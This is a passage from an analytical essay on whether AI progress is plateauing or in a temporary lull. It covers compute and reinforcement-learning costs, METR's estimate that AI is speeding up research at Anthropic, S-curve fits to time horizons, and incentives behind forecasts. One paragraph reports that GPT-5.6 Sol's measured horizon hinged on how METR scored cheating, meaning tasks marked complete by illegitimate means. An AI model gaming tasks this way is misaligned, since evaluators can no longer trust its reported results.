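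Google trained CoCa in about five days on 2,048 of its own chips, a run that would have cost a cloud customer less than $1 million. By this test, the projection was too high by a factor of about 80. The comparison favors CoCa because it omits the cost of earlier experiments and because Google also trained the model on billions of captioned pictures from outside ImageNet. But researchers avoid the costs projected from a fixed curve by using new data and better methods, and Thompson and colleagues had said that further progress would require more efficient methods.

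The 5% target has lost most of its meaning because it is below the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set. The industry also proved willing to spend more than $100 billion. Zitron estimates that lenders alone were providing nearly $250 billion a year for AI in 2026.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

When gains from pre-training shrank in 2024, companies turned to reinforcement learning, which had produced the first reasoning models. In October 2025, Ord argued that gains from reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive as well.

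Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both showed the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Matching the effect of 100 times as much compute while answering would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

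Companies could afford such increases because they started from almost nothing. If pre-training costs 1 unit, the total changes like this:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Each row after the first uses ten times as much reinforcement learning as the row before and should bring a similar improvement. The first increase barely raises the total budget, while the last multiplies it by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

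He estimated that from there, a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Most further progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model. A subscriber who pays about $1 a day for AI is unlikely to pay $1,000 for better answers to the same questions.

Critics of the argument replied that reinforcement learning also raises the level that longer reasoning can reach. A model without this training may get stuck even if it has 100 times as long to reason. Customers may also pay much more for a model that finishes a week's work than for one that answers a question.

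METR's time horizon grew faster in 2026 than before, and in April Epoch AI linked the acceleration in most of its measures to reasoning models. This is evidence that the easy gains had not run out in late 2025, since progress should have slowed if they had.

Ord's account of where the gains come from has held up better. In Redwood Research's test, models improved much more slowly when they had to answer without intermediate steps, so they still depend heavily on long reasoning. Companies have also found ways around the limit he described. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model is about five times larger. Making models bigger has apparently become worthwhile again. Companies don't publish how much compute they devote to reinforcement learning, so outsiders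 can't check directly whether its returns have followed Ord's curve.

### Ideas that are harder to find

Research labour has its own diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided progress into two parts:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found declines in farming, medicine and other fields.

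The result depends on counting each doubling as the same amount of progress. If we count transistors instead, each doubling added about as many as all the earlier ones combined, and researchers became more productive. But the doubling is the useful unit for forecasting, because forecasters need to know what it takes to keep an exponential trend going.

Chip companies sustained their gains for decades by hiring more people. AI companies have done the same since 2012, but a laboratory can't multiply its staff by 18 every few years, and new people take time to train. Progress that relies on a growing workforce will slow when hiring slows, unless something other than additional staff can do the work.

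### Chips, power, data and money to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. These are the results as multiples of the compute used for GPT-4:

| Limit | Largest possible run |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Supply of chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
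| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run using about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute was feasible, with power as the tightest limit and chips next. Counting from GPT-4's release, training compute would reach that size around the end of 2029 if it grew fourfold a year, or in the spring of 2028 if it grew sixfold. The estimate is more than two years old and its ranges are wide, but it gives little reason to expect physical limits to stop compute growth before 2028, and some reason to expect them to slow it soon afterwards.

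Data is the hardest of these limits to judge. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. If both grow equally, a run with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times the data. Developers may use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. Text written by other models, pictures and video can add to the supply. Reinforcement learning generates its own data, but very inefficiently. Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from pre-training.

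Funding could limit the growth of compute well before electricity or any other physical constraint does. At Nvidia's figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt site would cost $400 billion to $500 billion, more than twice the revenue Anthropic projects for 2029. A company can use such a site for several years and many purposes, so a single training run would account for only part of the cost. But lenders and investors have to provide most of the money in advance, and growth could slow if they became unwilling to do so.

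### AI as a research worker

Until recently, people did all the research labour. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the same figure, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. He estimated with every model that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

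Code is only one part of research, so a more useful test is whether the models improve faster. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval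 of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of models also mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Todd had suggested in the spring that Anthropic might be catching up after a period behind the leaders. The 1.4 should get at least as much weight as the 1.9 in estimates of how fast the whole field is moving.

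Readers can't check most of the case for a doubling. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR described the kinds of evidence removed and could still publish its main conclusions. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

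Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate review of the report, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The agreement between the estimates suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but both organisations relied on Anthropic's data.

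### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it by October, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

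If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why.

1. Algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. Suppose they had supplied half. If total growth doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Had they supplied two thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
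2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of two to three then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, Cotra thinks the necessary gain in labour may be about tenfold.

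Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and the answer depends heavily on an assumption in the second step.

Karthik Tadepalli challenges that assumption. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments, and METR ruled out only faster growth in the compute used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

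software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if both inputs grow by the same factor. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

The two estimates lead to different forecasts. Software labour can grow quickly once a model is good enough, because a company can run more copies of it, but compute for experiments requires the same chips, power and money as everything else. If Tadepalli is right, the new driver will reach the same limits as the old one sooner than METR's figure suggests.

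### Would the improvement sustain itself?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but doubts that the effect is strong enough to keep research speeding up without further help. Some people expect such a speed-up because each model could help build a better successor in less time. Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

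Suppose self-sustaining feedback turns every gain into a second gain of the same size. Feedback five to ten times weaker would turn a gain of 10 points into a second gain of 1 to 2 points, then a third of 0.1 to 0.4, and so on, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 points. AI would then add 11–25% to progress, and the effect would fade unless people and computers kept supplying new gains.

METR's central figures imply a larger contribution from AI than Naam's model does. If progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for 80% of that gain, AI adds about 70% to the old pace. With Tadepalli's correction, it adds less than 45%. The comparison is rough because Naam's model is more detailed and METR measured a change over one year at a single company. Even a 70% increase would be too small for the feedback to sustain itself.

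Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chips, where the added resource was newly hired researchers rather than AI. If Naam is right, doubling research productivity could maintain the present pace for a few more years without increasing it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that faster work by individuals will lead to faster progress. Many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain responsible for the work between tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas.

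In his September article, Naam cited the lack of any visible acceleration as one of his arguments. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is evidence against that argument in the case of well-specified tasks at Anthropic. Naam had acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

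## What evidence would distinguish a plateau from a temporary lull?

A lull can look like a plateau while it lasts. The shape of the progress curve so far doesn't settle which it is, because an S-curve bends too little in its early part for anyone to notice that it will level off.

### S-curves and exponentials

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the quantity measured, such as METR's time horizon, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The midpoint t₀, also called the inflection, is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and its yearly gains start to shrink. Long before that date, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and the formula is almost the same as

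h(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀))

which is an exponential. An S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below this exponential, and one that has reached 10% is 10% below it. If the horizon doubles every seven months at first, it reaches 10% of the ceiling 22 months before the midpoint.

METR can't measure horizons precisely enough to detect a 10% gap between an S-curve and an exponential. It put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes, with a range of 67 to 271, or about a factor of two either way. An S-curve doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential until its midpoint. Combining many models narrows the uncertainty, but early data still contain almost no information about the ceiling. When the horizon is ten hours, a curve that levels off at 1,000 hours and one that levels off at 10,000 differ by less than 1%.

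METR did not fit a logistic curve to its own data, partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available.

### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR had considered an S-curve in its original study and placed the inflection far in the future. The new paper placed it at 6 June 2025.

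An inflection on that date implies a ceiling of about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. METR measured 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 for Grok 4 in July, which puts the curve at roughly 103 minutes in early June, and an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection.

METR had already measured a longer horizon by the time the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper's data, reached 289 minutes, though with a range of 109 to 1,225. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that February. By then METR had revised its tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher on the new set. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.3 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person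 about a working week, or some 40 hours.

The low ceiling comes from the way Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, counts about 900 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, at five. The newest models therefore determined most of the curve. Their horizons rose in fairly even steps, from 91 to 110, 137 and 162 minutes, which resembles the middle of an S-curve, where it is nearly straight. A logistic curve with this midpoint and ceiling that passes through the last model gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute instead of five, but that miss adds little to the total error.

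The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve minimises a different error and because they judged each curve on the data used to fit it. They did have some reason to suspect a slowdown, since the horizon doubled about every eight and a half months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with every seven months over the long run.

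They also offered a second model, which treats ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. The parameters γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Each technology follows its own S-curve. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add, so a new technology can keep the product growing while an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved this for a simplified case with several evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each technology passes its midpoint, and flattens after the last one.

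Ge and colleagues fitted two S-curves to METR's data, a base curve with its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and a reasoning curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Replacing the S-curves with exponentials raised the average squared error from 204 to 2,875. The researchers concluded that progress would soon level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

The product model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from 162 minutes to about seven hours by September. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours is far above that, and even further above the product model's projection. METR had changed its tasks again, but the change would have to have inflated the result more than fivefold for the model's projection to be correct.

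Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible but wanted to show how fragile the case for it was. They did not present either curve as a rigorous forecast. They were right that the case is fragile, because if every method has a ceiling, continued growth depends on new methods, and no curve fitted to the old ones can predict when those will arrive.

### What each would look like

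Other evidence can help where the curve doesn't:

| Evidence | In a plateau | In a lull |
|---|---|---|
| Money, compute and research effort | Keep growing while results slow | May have paused or moved elsewhere |
| Different measures of ability | Nearly all slow, including those companies don't train for | Some slow and others don't |
| Unreleased models | Little better than public ones | May be well ahead |
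| New benchmarks with room to improve | Successive models score about the same | Scores often keep rising |
| New methods | None restores the earlier pace | One does |

No single kind of evidence is enough to distinguish a plateau from a lull. A lull can affect almost every measure for a while, and a company can have one excellent unreleased model just before progress stops.

### Slower results with growing inputs

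It is hard to know how much of a slowdown is due to inputs that have stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), allows a rough estimate. It compares models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences between them mainly show the effect of compute. The rest of the field's progress then comes from better algorithms.

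On this estimate, the best models would improve by about 0.3 units a year (about 7 ECI points) if training compute stayed constant, compared with the actual 0.55 (13 points). Progress could therefore fall by almost half if companies stopped increasing their training compute, even if researchers remained just as inventive. The estimate is very uncertain because the three families gave quite different results. Progress at constant compute could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the fall could be anything from a tenth to four fifths.

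If the pace of progress halved while training compute still grew at least fourfold a year, that would be much stronger evidence of a plateau. The comparison has to match progress with earlier spending, because companies buy chips and start training months before they release a model. Money spent in the month of a weak release may be for the next model.

### Measures that nobody is aiming at

Companies choose which abilities to improve, and the results can be mistaken for general progress or general stagnation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' actual scores with those predicted from their overall ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the companies specialise.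 If one of them moved its effort from images to programming, its image scores could stall even though its research was going well.

Two measures that flatten together may also provide little more evidence than one if both reflect the same overall ability. In the same paper, a model's overall ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

Tests that companies don't train for are more useful. Epoch AI's study of acceleration found that progress sped up on ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index but stayed steady on WeirdML. If the first three flattened while WeirdML scores kept rising, the most likely explanation would be that training aimed at programming and mathematics had used up its easy gains. A plateau in the whole field should slow progress on WeirdML too.

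### Models that outsiders can't use

Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 show how misleading public models can be. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 in early February and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.3 in mid-April. That is a gain of 0.7 points in ten weeks, compared with about three points at the trend rate since 2024.

But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners. Todd noted that on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and it scored 161.0. From February to June, Anthropic's public models had gained 5.4 points, almost exactly in line with the trend.

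Outsiders rarely get to check unreleased models. The closest they have come is METR's assessment at Anthropic, which used internal data and found that progress had sped up. The cause is disputed, but faster progress counts against a plateau whatever its cause. However, one company can keep improving while others stall, so supporting a claim about the whole field would require similar access to several companies.

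A model far above the trend warrants as much caution as a weak one. Todd thought Mythos might be a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run. Such a run brings future progress forward, so the next few models may look disappointing until the trend catches up, even though underlying progress hasn't slowed.

### Benchmarks with room to move

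A benchmark is most sensitive when models get about half of it right. Under the logistic formula behind ECI, a small gain in ability raises a score of 50% about five times as much as it raises a score of 5% or 95%. Flat scores near either end are therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes two new tests. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and can work for weeks. The best model scored 56% in July, which left room for a clear change in either direction. In EBR-bench, models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI found little sign that they do. This weakness would be evidence of a stall only if several later generations also failed to learn, despite efforts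 to teach them.

Scoring rules can also create an apparent plateau. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, where a model gets a task marked as complete by illegitimate means. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

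Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours almost five months earlier. A reader could therefore have used the same tests of GPT-5.6 Sol to report either no progress or a more than twentyfold increase. Those tasks could not reliably measure the higher figure, and Kinniment and colleagues found no slowdown when they used longer tasks in November.

### Waiting for a new method

A new method could restore the trend, but this is the hardest thing to judge because it depends on work that may not exist yet. The last change of method gives some idea of the timing. OpenAI released o1-preview ten weeks before Ge and colleagues' estimated midpoint for base models, so the replacement was already on sale by the time outsiders could see that gains from the old method were slowing.

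The most useful evidence during a slowdown is whether any young method is improving quickly from a low level, even if it doesn't yet set records. If none is, a plateau is more likely, but this wouldn't prove one, since a new method may still come later. A sensible rule is to call a slowdown a plateau only once it has lasted longer than previous lulls, and to treat that judgement as open to revision.

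### How soon could anyone tell?

Before explaining a slowdown, forecasters have to notice it. Suppose the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year, and new record holders typically land 3 points above or below the trend line. A common threshold for a surprising result is two standard deviations, or 6 points here. The waiting time is then

months to detection = (2 × scatter) / (shortfall per month)

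If progress stops, the score falls behind by 1.25 points a month and crosses the threshold after 4.8 months. If the pace halves, the score takes 9.6 months to cross it.

In Epoch AI's analysis of 17 record holders up to the end of 2025, the trend since April 2024 was 15.5 points a year. The published measures of fit imply a scatter of about 2.9 points, close to the assumed 3.

| Assumptions | Complete stop | Pace halves |
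|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, scatter of 3 | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| Epoch AI's trend and scatter | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |
| The same, with an uncertain trend line | About 5.6 months | About 13 months |

The last row allows for error in the estimated trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for the slope is 13 to 18 points a year, and this error matters more the further the line extends beyond the data. It delays detection of small slowdowns the most, because a halved pace takes longer to stand out and the line becomes less certain in the meantime. Detection takes longer still if random shocks have permanent effects, as in the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for costs.

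Much of the scatter comes from two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were well above the line. Later record holders have been closer to it, with a scatter of about 1.6 points. Using this figure would cut the time needed to detect a complete stop to two and a half months, but it would have given three false alarms since 2024, while the 4.5-month threshold would have given none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1 each held the record for more than two and a half months, and progress continued after all three.

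The trend has also held for one new data point. Extending it from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 gives a score of about 160 for late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out and scored 161.3.

Detecting a change faster means accepting more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test how quickly its method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it took two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the change did. Raising noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. In simulations of steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

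At that rate, most alarms would be wrong unless real changes were common. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 out of 100 periods and the method catches every case. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be right. The paper recommends using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate. On the historical record, the method put the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times the earlier pace, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had chosen.

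Epoch AI found that data to the end of 2025 favoured a line with a bend over a straight one by a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put about 85% on the bend. Even with that hindsight, the 90% range for the bend's date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A slowdown of similar size could be just as hard to date.

### A limit on detecting acceleration

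Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out how much data an ideal observer would need to detect an acceleration in AI research. In their model, ideas arrive at random, and each improves AI by the same percentage. If progress is steady, the average wait for the next idea never changes. If AI is speeding up its own development, each idea shortens the next wait. The observer sees every idea, knows the original pace and knows how strong the acceleration would be. For a 5% chance of error either way, the number of ideas needed is roughly

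n ≈ 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each idea. The formula is accurate when ℓ is small. Evidence builds up with the cube of the number of ideas, because later waits differ more and more from the steady case. That is why an acceleration half as strong needs only about 1.6 times as many ideas to detect, not twice as many.

If each idea doubles the quality of the software and feedback is as strong as in the paper's illustration, each wait for an idea is on average 24% shorter than the last. The observer then needs to see nine ideas. By then, only 9% of the expected time remains before progress in the model becomes infinitely fast. An observer who doesn't know the original pace may need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this.

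A slowdown would be harder to detect than an acceleration. If each wait were longer than the last by the same factor, the observer would need about as many ideas, but they would take much longer to arrive. Nine ideas would take about four times the original average wait if progress were accelerating, nine times if it were steady and 33 times if it were slowing. A real observer could reach a verdict before the ninth idea, because a long wait is also evidence, but would still have fewer new results to learn from each year.

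Li and colleagues warn that their numbers are not forecasts. Nobody outside a laboratory sees individual ideas arrive, and a public model may combine dozens of them. Their analysis also assumes an observer who knows in advance which two possibilities to compare. Anyone watching real AI progress will know less, so the delays in the table for ECI are probably too short.

### GPT-4's year at the top

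The longest period without a new top score on the index began in March 2023, when GPT-4 took the lead. It held the lead for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted 98 days. The median time in the lead for the 17 models that took it between GPT-4 and June 2026 was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the chart can be read in two ways. A long lead reflects both the technology and how long OpenAI's rivals took to catch up.

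GPT-4 was also an unusually big step. It scored about 5 points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to those years. The line rose by 8.3 points a year, so it took seven months to reach GPT-4's score. When the run ended, GPT-4 was about 3 points below the line, an unremarkable gap of roughly one standard deviation.

A forecaster in 2023 wouldn't have had that line. If the index had existed then, the forecaster could have measured progress from GLaM, the record holder of December 2021, to GPT-4, which gives 13 points a year. A forecast extending that rate from GPT-4's score, with a scatter of 2.9 points, would have triggered the two-standard-deviation alarm in August 2023. By the end of February 2024 it would have been about 12 points too high. The alarm would have correctly indicated that progress was slower than before, but it couldn't have shown whether the slowdown would last.

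METR's time horizon measurements would have supported the alarm. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and the best model tested from the following 12 months reached less than nine, whereas doubling every seven months would have given 17. Saturated tests alone don't explain the slowdown, because the index combines more than 50 benchmarks, many of which were far too hard for GPT-4.

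Going by Epoch AI's estimates, the leading public models of 2024 were not much bigger than GPT-4, so the slowdown did not show that greater scale had stopped working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the lead in June 2024, used only about 30% more training compute than GPT-4 had 15 months earlier. At fourfold growth a year, it would have used almost six times as much. Anthropic's chief executive described Sonnet as a mid-sized model, so it doesn't show the largest training run that anyone could have paid for. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used less compute than GPT-4, but that estimate is based on the model's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to explain them.

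Nobody outside the companies could test their unreleased models, and the new method became public only when OpenAI released o1-preview, 18 months after GPT-4. Progress on Epoch AI's index then ran at nearly twice its earlier pace, which makes GPT-4's long lead part of a lull. This took time to establish because the index's margins of uncertainty are wide for older models. The first record holder whose whole range lies above GPT-4's is o1, released in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4.

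## Do incentives and hype distort the forecasts?

It can take a long time to measure whether progress has levelled off or only slowed temporarily, so people also rely on the judgement of researchers and company leaders, many of whom gain money, influence or attention if others believe them. Most scored forecasts of AI's abilities in 2025 and 2026 were about right or too cautious, despite a common suspicion that these incentives make powerful AI look closer than it is. The incentives probably do affect what company leaders promise.

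### Taylor's argument

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam". A timeline is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Taylor argued that money and social pressure make these estimates too short.

She started with fundraising. Someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project seems more valuable if advanced AI is near. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project later won European Union funding, which Taylor put at €1.3 billion, but 2019 passed without any such simulation. The case shows that a wildly optimistic date doesn't necessarily deter funders, but not that the date won the money or that projects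 with more realistic forecasts did worse.

Fear of a rival can justify even more spending. The US Air Force used a supposed Soviet lead in missiles to argue for building more of its own, and some American computer scientists used Japan's Fifth Generation project in a similar way. Taylor had heard people argue that careful groups needed resources now because careless ones would otherwise build AGI first. The careful groups also had a reason to keep their evidence private, since publishing it might help the careless ones, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the forecast. Taylor told a colleague that one such organisation's claim was "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

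Taylor also thought the field silenced its critics. In a 1965 paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time could not produce general intelligence. The AI researcher Seymour Papert dismissed a third of the paper as gossip, and Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum strongly disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him.

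Gary Marcus got a milder version of this treatment in 2018, when he said on Twitter that he had been pointing out deep learning's limits since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, asked where his solutions were. Yann LeCun replied that he and others were at least trying to fix the problem, and a DeepMind scientist suggested that Marcus submit papers to a research conference instead of writing for The New Yorker. Taylor objected that a critic can be right without having an alternative. If every critic has to propose a better route to AGI, each criticism also becomes an account of how AGI might arrive soon.

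She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them, and did not think that most people were consciously lying. To show how far belief in near-term AGI had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She accepted that AGI might arrive within 20 years and that deep learning might change the world through narrower uses.

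### Her readers' replies

Some readers thought "scam" and "lie" were the wrong words for honest but biased beliefs. The more damaging objection was that Taylor had looked for bias in only one direction. One reader wrote that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom associated short timelines with hype. Researchers who remembered earlier funding collapses were especially worried that exaggeration would cause another. Another reader pointed out that a researcher can get most of the benefits of hype by saying that AGI is far away but narrow AI will be hugely important.

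The way researchers reacted to Marcus turned out to be poor evidence for Taylor's argument. Lipton wrote that she had quoted him out of context, and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a note to her essay. LeCun regularly told audiences that truly intelligent machines were very far off. One reader wrote that researchers had attacked Dreyfus because they thought AGI was close, but attacked Marcus for suggesting that anyone serious thought so.

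The most general reply used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

If someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, the fraction is 1 and Taylor's essay should not change anyone's mind. Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written that essay, and that courts hear one side at a time and some cases are stronger than others. This is a fair defence of writing a one-sided essay, but courts also hear the other side before they decide.

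The same formula shows that an incentive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, but rarely makes it evidence for the opposite. Suppose a founder who is raising money would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming by then, and also 90% of the time if it weren't. The prediction then carries no information, so listeners should leave their estimate unchanged, not move it to a later date because the founder has something to sell. If the founder would make the prediction only 60% of the time when it was false, a listener who started with a 20% probability of AGI within five years should move to about 27%.

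One reader suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, to measure the pressure in both directions. Six years later, another reader admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. This reader wrote that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated it.

### Incentives on every side

Almost everyone who makes forecasts about AI has some interest in the answer, and many have interests that conflict.

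| Group | Reasons to predict AI soon | Reasons to predict it later, or say little |
|---|---|---|
| Company founders | Attracting investors and staff | Others can check a dated promise, and talk of powerful AI invites regulation |
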